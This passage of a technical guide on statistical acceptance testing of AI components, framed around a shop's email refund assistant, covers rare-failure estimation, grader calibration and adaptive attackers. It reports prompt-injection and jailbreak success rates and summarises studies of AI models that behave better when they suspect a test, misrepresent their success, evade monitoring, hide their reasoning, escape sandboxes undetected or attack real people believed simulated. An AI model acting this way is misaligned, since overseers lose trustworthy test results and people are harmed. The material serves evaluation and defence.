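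|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the grader, which was also a language model. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag 63% of requests even if the tested model never failed.

Angell and colleagues then built altered copies by shifting each model's internal activations towards unsafe replies. They chose the size of shift likely to give the steadiest estimates. These estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, however, 10,000 ordinary replies contain only about one failure on average, so they are a weak reference. The comparison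 also left out requests for which those replies contained no failure, so it does not test the method on much rarer failures.

The estimates also changed greatly when a request was reworded. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. The shop may therefore learn little about the next variation of a planted text from even a precise estimate for one version.

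The method requires the model's weights, so a shop that uses a hosted model would need the supplier to run it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering, whereas the email assistant takes several steps and uses tools.

Later methods can estimate the probability of rarer events, though mostly in small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered copy without examples of the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where they could best check the estimates, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate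 on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an altered copy. They shift the sampling budget toward unfinished replies that look likely to end in failure.

### Changing the inputs instead

A tester can also choose inputs by importance sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for benchmarks on which models rarely fail, and reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

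The shop could do this with a hosted model, because its own program draws the emails. In the earlier example, 90% of hostile emails have planted text in the body and succeed 0.01% of the time, while the other 10% have it in an attachment and succeed 0.5% of the time. The shop could draw half its test emails from each group, then count each attachment failure as 0.2 and each body failure as 1.8. It would get an equally precise estimate of the average failure rate with fewer than half the trials.

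This does not help when a test produces no failures. The shop would have run fewer emails with text in the body, so it would need 1.8 times as many trials to rule out the possibility that all the failures were in those emails.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and needs only the model's replies. They used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would answer a random prompt with at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing time.

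They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. They then made variations of those prompts, accepting only ones that stayed above that length, and again kept the top tenth. After a third round, about 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%

This took 3,700 prompts, among which ordinary sampling would have produced about one such response.

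The method needs a score for how close each trial came to failing. Response length can serve as that score, but a refund either happens or doesn't, so the shop would have to devise one. RareTrap also uses artificial prompts, built at random from the vocabulary of a small model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

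*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method that repeatedly modifies outputs and favours those with more extreme scores. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Lower bounds from the tree of outputs

The possible outputs for one input form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an output is the product of the token probabilities along its path. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches this tree for harmful outputs and adds up their probabilities.

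Suppose a search of the email assistant's tree finds two branches that end in a wrongful refund. The first requires a token with a probability of 2% followed by one with 5%, and the second requires tokens with probabilities of 1% and 3%. All other tokens on both paths are certain. The assistant's failure probability on that email is then at least

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.13%

The two probabilities add because a single run cannot follow both branches. Unexplored branches may contain more failures, but they can't reduce the total. The total is therefore a lower bound on the probability of failure, with no confidence level attached, provided the grader is right and the token probabilities match those in service.

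The search can stop as soon as a branch becomes harmful, because nothing the model generates afterwards can undo the failure. This works for refunds, since later text does not bring the money back. Nazeri and colleagues choose where to look next by favouring branches that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful replies. A poor search finds fewer failures, so its lower bound is less useful but still true.

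The tree search method was tested on Phi-4 and two Llama models. In the experiments described in detail, each search was limited to 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found no harmful replies, so its lower bound on their probability was always zero. For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.8, the tree search showed that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling gave an upper bound of 4.9%, about 80,000 times as high.

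In three of the four experiments, the grader only checked for words on a short list. Some of the replies it counted as harmful named a common network tool and warned that using it without permission was illegal. The bounds are exact for the appearance of those words, but a person might not judge every such reply harmful.

**A lower bound can justify rejecting a component but never accepting it.** If the shop required every hostile email to have a failure probability of at most 0.1%, the lower bound of 0.13% in the example would be enough to reject the assistant. A lower bound of 0.0001% would not show that the assistant was safe, because the true probability could still be 50%. A search that finds no failures gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of every component.

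The shop's actual criterion limits the average failure rate, so one bad email may not be enough to reject the component. If one in 10,000 inputs is that email, failing on it every time raises the average by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A test of 1,000 hostile emails may miss the most effective one among the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst input will be in a larger set. They estimate the failure probability p of each test input and convert it into a score:

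score = −ln(−ln p)

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest values tend towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. If that distribution is the Gumbel, the points approach a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that it is, fit the line and extend it to larger numbers of inputs.

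Suppose the worst of the shop's 1,000 emails succeeds 1% of the time and the tenth-worst 0.1%. A line through those two points gives:

| Number of emails | Failure probability of the worst |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

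*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates that reflects the different consequences of underestimating and overestimating. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes a false alarm. Underestimates are more serious for the shop because they could lead it to accept a component it should reject.

Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one particular sentence, which Jones and colleagues could calculate with little computation, rather than the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

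Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of a single sentence. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the set at random, so most requests had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the effect of a new kind of attack would be harder.

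The forecasts also assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude.

### Which decisions the methods can support

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Use in an acceptance decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | Ability to run the component | Test inputs match the agreed distribution | Accept or reject |
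| Importance sampling of outputs | Usually the model's weights | The altered copy covers every important way of failing | Find weaknesses and estimate their size |
| Importance sampling of inputs | Ability to run the component and control the inputs | The probability of each input is known | Accept or reject, with a bound that allows for the weights |
| Sampling in stages | Replies only | A score shows how close each trial came to failure | Compare versions on the same inputs |
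| Tree search | Token probabilities and internal activations | A failure cannot be undone later in the output | Reject only |
| Tail extrapolation | Failure probabilities for many inputs | The trend continues and the inputs do not change | Decide how much more to test or when to review an approval |

All of these methods also depend on correct grading. If the shop has the model's weights, it could use tree search or importance sampling before the acceptance test to look for weaknesses that lead to disclosures. It would still need about three million clean trials to show by testing alone that the disclosure rate is at most one in a million.

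## Realistic inputs and reliable grading

The shop's 2,995 clean trials support its 0.1% tolerance only if the test emails resemble the hostile emails that will arrive in service, the grader marks each run correctly, and the trials are independent. Running more trials does not correct bias in the emails or the grading.

### Drawing inputs from real traffic

The shop can draw real emails at random from its own mailbox. These contain the typos, forwarded threads and half-finished questions that invented emails tend to lack. The sample should cover a whole year, since customers write about refunds more often after a holiday sale than in a quiet month.

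Testers can measure fairly common failures from real use alone. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%.

Hostile emails are too rare for this approach. If 100 of the shop's 200,000 monthly emails carry planted text, a random sample of 2,995 will contain one or two of them. That is why the shop's criterion adds planted text to genuine emails, and it makes the realism of the test depend on the list of attack types. Suppose 1% of the hostile emails in service use a method that is missing from the list and always works. Even if the assistant just meets the tolerance on all the others, its failure rate will be

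0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times the tolerance, and the test would give no sign of it.

### Wording

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often an input causes a failure, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation between attack methods. It describes a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that publishes tests for AI systems. The benchmark rewrites each harmful request using tactics such as role-play or translation into another language. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's share of safe replies by more than 30 percentage points, though all but one also made at least one model safer. The benchmark counts every tactic equally, so weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones.

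To cover a wide range of wordings, the shop should have several people write the planted texts.

### Test items that leak

If a test email was in the model's training data, the assistant may handle it safely only because the model has learned that text. Suppose half the shop's planted texts come from public lists that the model saw in training, and the assistant never fails on those. If it fails on 0.2% of new texts, its measured failure rate would be 0.1%.

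Models with web access can also come across leaked answers during a test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), some of its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

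For its safety benchmark, MLCommons publishes a practice set of requests and holds back an official set. The jailbreak benchmark uses requests from the practice set but keeps the wording of the attacks secret. The shop should likewise write its own planted texts and replace any that the supplier has seen. It can also compare the assistant's results on public and private texts. If the assistant resists the public texts much better, the shop should disregard the public results.

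### Models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release and presents results from this work in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). This figure comes from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

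Because the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, it is difficult to compare runs with and without that suspicion. A tester would find only about 40 without it in every 1,000. The 96% figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, whether it behaved better in those runs, or how often it considers the same possibility in ordinary use.

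Test recognition distorts the measured failure rate if the model suspects a test more often during tests than in service and behaves differently when it does. Suppose the email assistant never fails when it suspects a test, and otherwise fails 0.5% of the time. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, its measured failure rate is 0.02%, and it would pass the shop's 7,752-trial plan 93% of the time. If it suspects a test in 10% of the hostile emails it receives in service, it fails on 0.45% of them, more than four times the tolerance.

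Research so far has found effects in both directions. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable production work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective moved the success rate in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may therefore seem less safe than it is in use.

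The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite effect, but calls the result tentative. The experiment, which took a couple of days, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. A team therefore can't assume that a result for one version of a model applies to the next.

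Anthropic's investigators look for such effects with tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scores each transcript. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the scores indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use these percentages to correct a measured failure rate.

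Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The shop should count a wrongful refund as a failure even if the assistant wrote that the customer was fictional.

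A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

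The shop's best protection is a test that looks the same as ordinary service. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a research assistant's work at an AI company, and the models they tested could not reliably distinguish the simulated runs from real deployment data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment as one of the company's methods, along with fixed tests and monitoring of real use. For the email assistant, the shop could use plausible customers and order histories, and a refund tool that returns its normal replies but moves no money.

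The shop can also measure the effect directly by running the same emails with and without a line that mentions a test. Wrongful refunds at rates near 0.1% are too rare for this comparison, so the shop should use attacks that succeed more often or an assistant with weaker instructions.

### Calibrating a model grader

Language models can grade thousands of runs cheaply, but they make mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to allow for these mistakes in an acceptance test. People grade a small set of runs, and the model grades the same runs plus a much larger set.

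Two rates describe the grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. If the component's real failure probability is R, the grader flags a trial with probability

TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

The shop could use this procedure for its separate limit on mistakes with genuine customers. Suppose it tolerates mistakes in 5% of replies. People mark 1,000 replies and find 20 mistakes. The model grader flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 good replies, which gives an estimated TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%. The tolerance α then becomes

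α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25%

An assistant exactly at the 5% tolerance would on average have 9.25% of its replies flagged.

The grader now marks 10,000 further replies. The shop can't accept every result below 9.25%, because the two error rates are only estimates and the flagged share also varies by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore subtract a margin:

margin = 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

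Here N is the number of replies that only the model grader marks, n₁ is the number of failures in the human-marked set, and n₀ is the number of good replies in it. The factor 1.645 sets the chance of false acceptance at about 5%. With the shop's numbers, the margin is 1.3 percentage points, so the shop accepts the assistant if the grader flags fewer than 7.9% of the replies.

If the real failure rate is 2%, the grader will flag about 6.7% and the assistant will usually pass. A team that skipped the conversion and compared 6.7% with the original 5% would reject the assistant.

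Feng and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated data, with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels. They then used two collections of online comments, in which small models had to identify toxic or hateful text, and a set of safety prompts that the model Alpaca-7B answered. Llama models served as graders.

The procedure kept false acceptance near 5% in these experiments. With a reliable grader, it rejected far fewer good models than a test based on the human labels alone, but with a poor grader it could reject more. A version given the grader's exact error rates did better, so part of the procedure's weakness comes from having to estimate them.

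Feng and colleagues also compared their method with prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the grader's average without modelling its two kinds of error. Prediction-powered inference usually rejected fewer good models, especially when the grader was poor. They argue that their own method makes it easier to see what is wrong with a grader and choose a better one.

The calibration applies only to the grader as tested. On one of the comment collections, combining several grading prompts gave a higher TPR and a lower FPR than either of two single prompts. If the shop rewrites the grader's instructions, it has to calibrate the grader again. If it tries several graders, it should choose between them on separate data, because the one that does best on the calibration set may have done so partly by luck.

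### When human labels alone do better

In the shop's example, adding the model grader's 10,000 grades weakens the evidence. With 20 mistakes in 1,000 human-marked replies, the exact binomial upper bound on the assistant's failure rate is about 2.9%. If the model grader flags 6.7% of the larger set, the lowest tolerance the procedure can support is about 3.5%.

The grader flags 6.7% of replies, of which 4.9 percentage points are false alarms and 1.8 are real mistakes. A small error in the estimated false positive rate therefore has a large effect on the estimated failure rate.

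Feng and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the procedure rejects fewer good components than human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

For the shop's grader, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 2.8. With the same TPR, the grader would have to flag fewer than about one good reply in 200 to be worth using. The shop doesn't know R, so it has to estimate it from the human-marked replies to check the condition.

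Rare failures make the condition much harder to meet. Even a grader that catches every failure needs an FPR below about 1% when both the tolerance and the real failure rate are near 1%. Feng and colleagues warn that their formulas may be less accurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact methods such as Clopper–Pearson for those cases.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons published version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The text part starts with 1,200 requests from twelve categories, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A tester sends each request unaltered, then again with each attack tactic applied. A language model marks every reply as "violating" or "non-violating". The main result, called the resilience gap, is the drop in the share of non-violating replies when the attacks are applied.

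Goel and colleagues tested 39 models with openly available weights and did not name them in the results. On average, the share of safe replies fell from 79.9% without attacks to 60.1% with them. The benchmark also gives each model one of five grades, mostly by comparison with a reference model. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models dropped in grade, 29 by one level and six by two. In a smaller test with pictures as well as text, three of five models dropped a grade.

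Goel and colleagues chose a grader by comparing five candidates on replies whose correct labels they knew, using 921 items and attacked versions of them. The chosen grader passed 17.1% of the unsafe replies (its false non-violating rate) and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones (its false violating rate). The paper does not state what these rates are percentages of, but the other candidates' results rule out the alternatives. One candidate had rates of 84.8% and 1.3%, and another had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all the replies, at least 84.8% of the replies would have to be unsafe and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible. Taking them as shares of the replies that received each verdict leads to a similar contradiction.

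In the terms of Feng and colleagues, this grader has a TPR of 82.9% and an FPR of 29.7%. The share of replies it flags barely changes when failures are rare:

| Real failure rate | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29.7% |
| 0.1% | 29.8% |
| 1% | 30.2% |
| 10% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 56.3% |

Suppose a buyer uses the grader to test a model against a tolerance of 1%. The difference between a model that never fails and one at the tolerance is about half a percentage point. With 500 safe replies for calibration, the standard error of the FPR alone is

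√(0.297 × 0.703 / 500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

which is about four times as large. With 10,000 graded replies, a model that never fails would pass about 8% of the time, and one exactly at the tolerance 5% of the time. To give the perfect model a 95% chance of passing, the buyer would need people to label about 78,000 safe replies. By contrast, 299 clean trials marked correctly by people would be enough to accept it. For this grader, the left side of the condition is 0.28 and the right side never falls below 0.56, so human labels alone are better at every tolerance.

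The grader's errors also make the resilience gap harder to interpret. The grader flagged only 20.1% of replies to the unaltered requests. At the calibration set's FPR of 29.7%, it would have flagged more than that even if every reply were safe, so its FPR must have been lower on these replies. If attacks raise the FPR, some of the 19.8-point drop comes from the grader rather than the models. Under attack, the grader flagged 39.9% of replies, but if the calibration error rates apply there, only about 19% were unsafe.

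Goel and colleagues considered the benchmark's signal stable enough to show large differences between models, but they describe the grader's accuracy as below what they would accept for version 1.0. MLCommons calls the grader's error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Version 0.5 also covers only English and single exchanges. MLCommons announced that version 1.0, planned for the first quarter of 2026, would have a more accurate grader, more kinds of attack, more languages and public results for named models.

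### Grading the shop's security test

The program that checks each refund against the order record should read the payment records rather than the assistant's reply, because the reply may not mention the refund.

An AISI experiment illustrates the risk of giving a grader too little information. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while another program watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

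Disclosures are harder to grade than refunds. A program can search a reply for another customer's address or order number, but it may miss a paraphrase such as "your neighbour at number 12 ordered the same lamp". A model grader may catch that, though the planted text in the email could mislead the grader as well as the assistant. Goel and colleagues suggest using a grader from a different provider than the tested system, so the two are less likely to share weaknesses. They also suggest checking the grader before each release against a changing set of difficult cases.

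People can remove the false alarms by checking every reply that the program or the model grader flags. The shop then only has to allow for disclosures that both graders miss. It can estimate how many they miss by inserting known disclosures into replies and counting how many neither grader flags.

If the graders catch all 72 inserted disclosures, the shop can be 97.5% confident that they catch at least 95% of disclosures of that kind. An assistant that discloses data in 0.1% of trials would then have at least 0.095% of its trials flagged. If 3,882 trials produce no confirmed failure, the shop can rule out that rate, also at 97.5% confidence. The two calculations together have at most a 5% chance of error. With a perfect grader, the shop would need 887 fewer trials for the same overall confidence. The inserted disclosures must be as varied as real ones. If all 72 quote an order number, the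 result does not show whether the graders would notice a paraphrased address.

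## Testing against attackers who retry and adapt

The shop's test runs each hostile email once, but an attacker can keep writing. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, exactly the shop's tolerance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%. One attacker with a script could send 1,000 hostile emails in a day, as many as the shop normally receives in ten months.

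Testers measure the effect of retrying with the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches at least once in N tries. For the email assistant, one goal might be to get a refund on a particular order, and another to get a particular customer's address.

### Why some goals hold out longer

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard to reach. In practice, attackers reach some goals on the first attempt but fail to reach others after hundreds, so the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. NIST's repeated attacks on a Claude model showed this pattern.

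Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a Beta distribution. (They are a different team from the one behind *Noisy but Valid*.) If θ is the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds, the distribution gives each value of θ a weight proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The parameters α and β set the shape of the distribution of θ, and the average of θ is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, probability concentrates near zero, so many goals are very hard to reach.

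A goal with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that the attacker has still not reached, and for large N the result simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α controls how fast the attacker makes progress.

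Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in one of their simulations. A single attempt then succeeds about 9% of the time on average, but the success rate per attempt is below 1% for roughly 30% of the goals and below 0.1% for 12% of them.

| Attempts per goal | ASR@N with Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
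| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unreached goals by about 2.5, which is 10 to the power 0.4.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running every goal 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues propose a forecast from a smaller test, which they call SABER. The tester makes n attempts at each goal, finds the α and β that best fit the counts of successes, and extends the measured rate:

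ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

In the example above, 26.4% of the goals remain unreached after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, gives an estimate of 10.5% after 1,000 attempts, close to the exact figure of 10.6%.

The test of the forecast covered 159 harmful requests, three published attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders. Forecasts of ASR@1000 based on 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's measured success rate into the independent-attempts formula, was off by 12.04 points.

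The simpler method does badly because it assumes that a request that fails 100 times can never succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100 times, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

A tester can also use the forecast to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For one combination, the attacker needed 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of the requests, and the forecast was 466. For another, the attacker needed 320 and the forecast was 382.

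The shop could write 40 goals and make 100 attempts at each, which would cost about $120 at 3 cents a run. In the experiments, using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. But in every combination tested, the attacker eventually succeeded on at least 72% of the requests. By contrast, an assistant near the shop's tolerance would allow very few successes in 4,000 runs, perhaps none, and the shop would need successes to fit a curve.

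The ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but a second method overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the second method had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the first on 75%. A tester who compares methods using single-attempt results could therefore choose the one that works less well for a persistent attacker.

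Grading errors also accumulate, because one false alarm in any attempt counts as a successful attack. With the same model and attack method, changing the grader lowered ASR@1000 from 98% to 88%.

Under the Beta model, an attacker who keeps retrying eventually achieves every goal. Feng and colleagues add a version in which a fraction of the goals are impossible, so the curve levels off below 100%. This version suits the email assistant, because no wording can obtain a refund that the shop's code blocks. If the code rules out 10 of the 40 goals, ASR@N can never exceed 75%. The tester should work out this limit from the code, since a short test can't distinguish an impossible goal from one that attackers very rarely achieve.

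### Attackers who do not mind which goal they reach

A thief may not care which order the assistant refunds. If each attempt aims at a new goal picked at random, its chance of success is the average success rate across goals. The right-hand column of the table then gives the chance of at least one success, however much the goals differ in difficulty. At least one of ten attempts succeeds 61% of the time when each has a different goal, compared with 41% when all ten have the same goal.

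ASR@N thus understates the danger from an attacker who gives up on hard goals. The email assistant's figures of 9.5% and 63% describe this kind of attacker, who sends new emails like those in the test. An attacker who keeps resending one randomly chosen email is less likely to succeed on average, because that email may never work.

### From retrying to adapting

An attacker who retries the same attack has the same chance of success each time, but one who adapts uses each reply to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success rises with each attempt.

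In a simplified case, exactly one of 1,024 possible wordings works, and it works every time. An attacker who tries wordings at random in the 25 practice emails in the shop's criterion has a 2.4% chance of finding it. If each reply reveals which half of the remaining wordings contains the right one, ten practice emails are always enough. Real replies reveal less, but an attacker can still learn something from a polite refusal, a request for an order number or an attempted refund. A curve measured with one fixed attack method can't predict the result, because an attacker who adapts changes the method.

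In NIST's January 2025 tests of a Claude model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) developed for the evaluation succeeded 81% of the time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) provides the most systematic evidence. It tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks. The defences variously relied on added instructions, extra training and filters, so the result is hard to attribute to a flaw in any one approach.

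The 90% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues found undermines the original near-zero rates as evidence of security, because the original tests used attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. It does not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, since Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent that had a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent would meet, the clean result would put its average failure rate below about 4%. The researcher's attack came from outside that sample, so the bound did not apply to it.

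Figures for a repaired weakness need similar care. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new filter in Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't measure how often the filter would block a new one. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

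### Putting an adaptive attacker into the test

The shop's criterion already lets testers tune each planted text on up to 25 practice emails. They should then freeze the text, run it once in a fresh customer email, and count only that run as a trial. If they also count practice emails, the attacker's many early failures will make the assistant look safer than it is.

Variations of one tuned text do not count as independent trials, so the testers have to tune 2,995 texts separately. That is a lot of work for people, so in practice an attack program does most of it and human testers look for what the program misses.

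Public competitions can bring in many more people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large one on indirect prompt injection. They include staff of the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government AI institutes. An organization that buys a model will not run its own competition, but it can ask whether the model has been through one.

### What a failed search proves

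When a skilled team looks for a working attack and finds none, the natural conclusion is that the component is secure. To see how far the evidence goes, a tester can treat the whole search as one trial. Let q be the probability that a search by a comparable team, with the same budget, succeeds. If m independent teams have all failed, the upper bound on q at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Teams that searched and failed | Upper bound on the next team's chance |
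|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

After one team's search fails, the next team could still have a 95% chance of success. The formula does not include the number of emails the team sent, because thousands of emails from the same people with the same ideas count as one search. Real teams also read the same papers and use the same tools, so ten teams may amount to fewer than ten independent searches.

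The shop can learn more by checking how good the team is. It could prepare 20 copies of the assistant, each weakened in a different way, and ask the team to break them without saying how they differ. If the team breaks 16, it finds about 80% of weaknesses of that difficulty. Someone who thought it 90% likely that the real assistant had such a weakness should then lower that probability, after a failed search, to

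0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 64%

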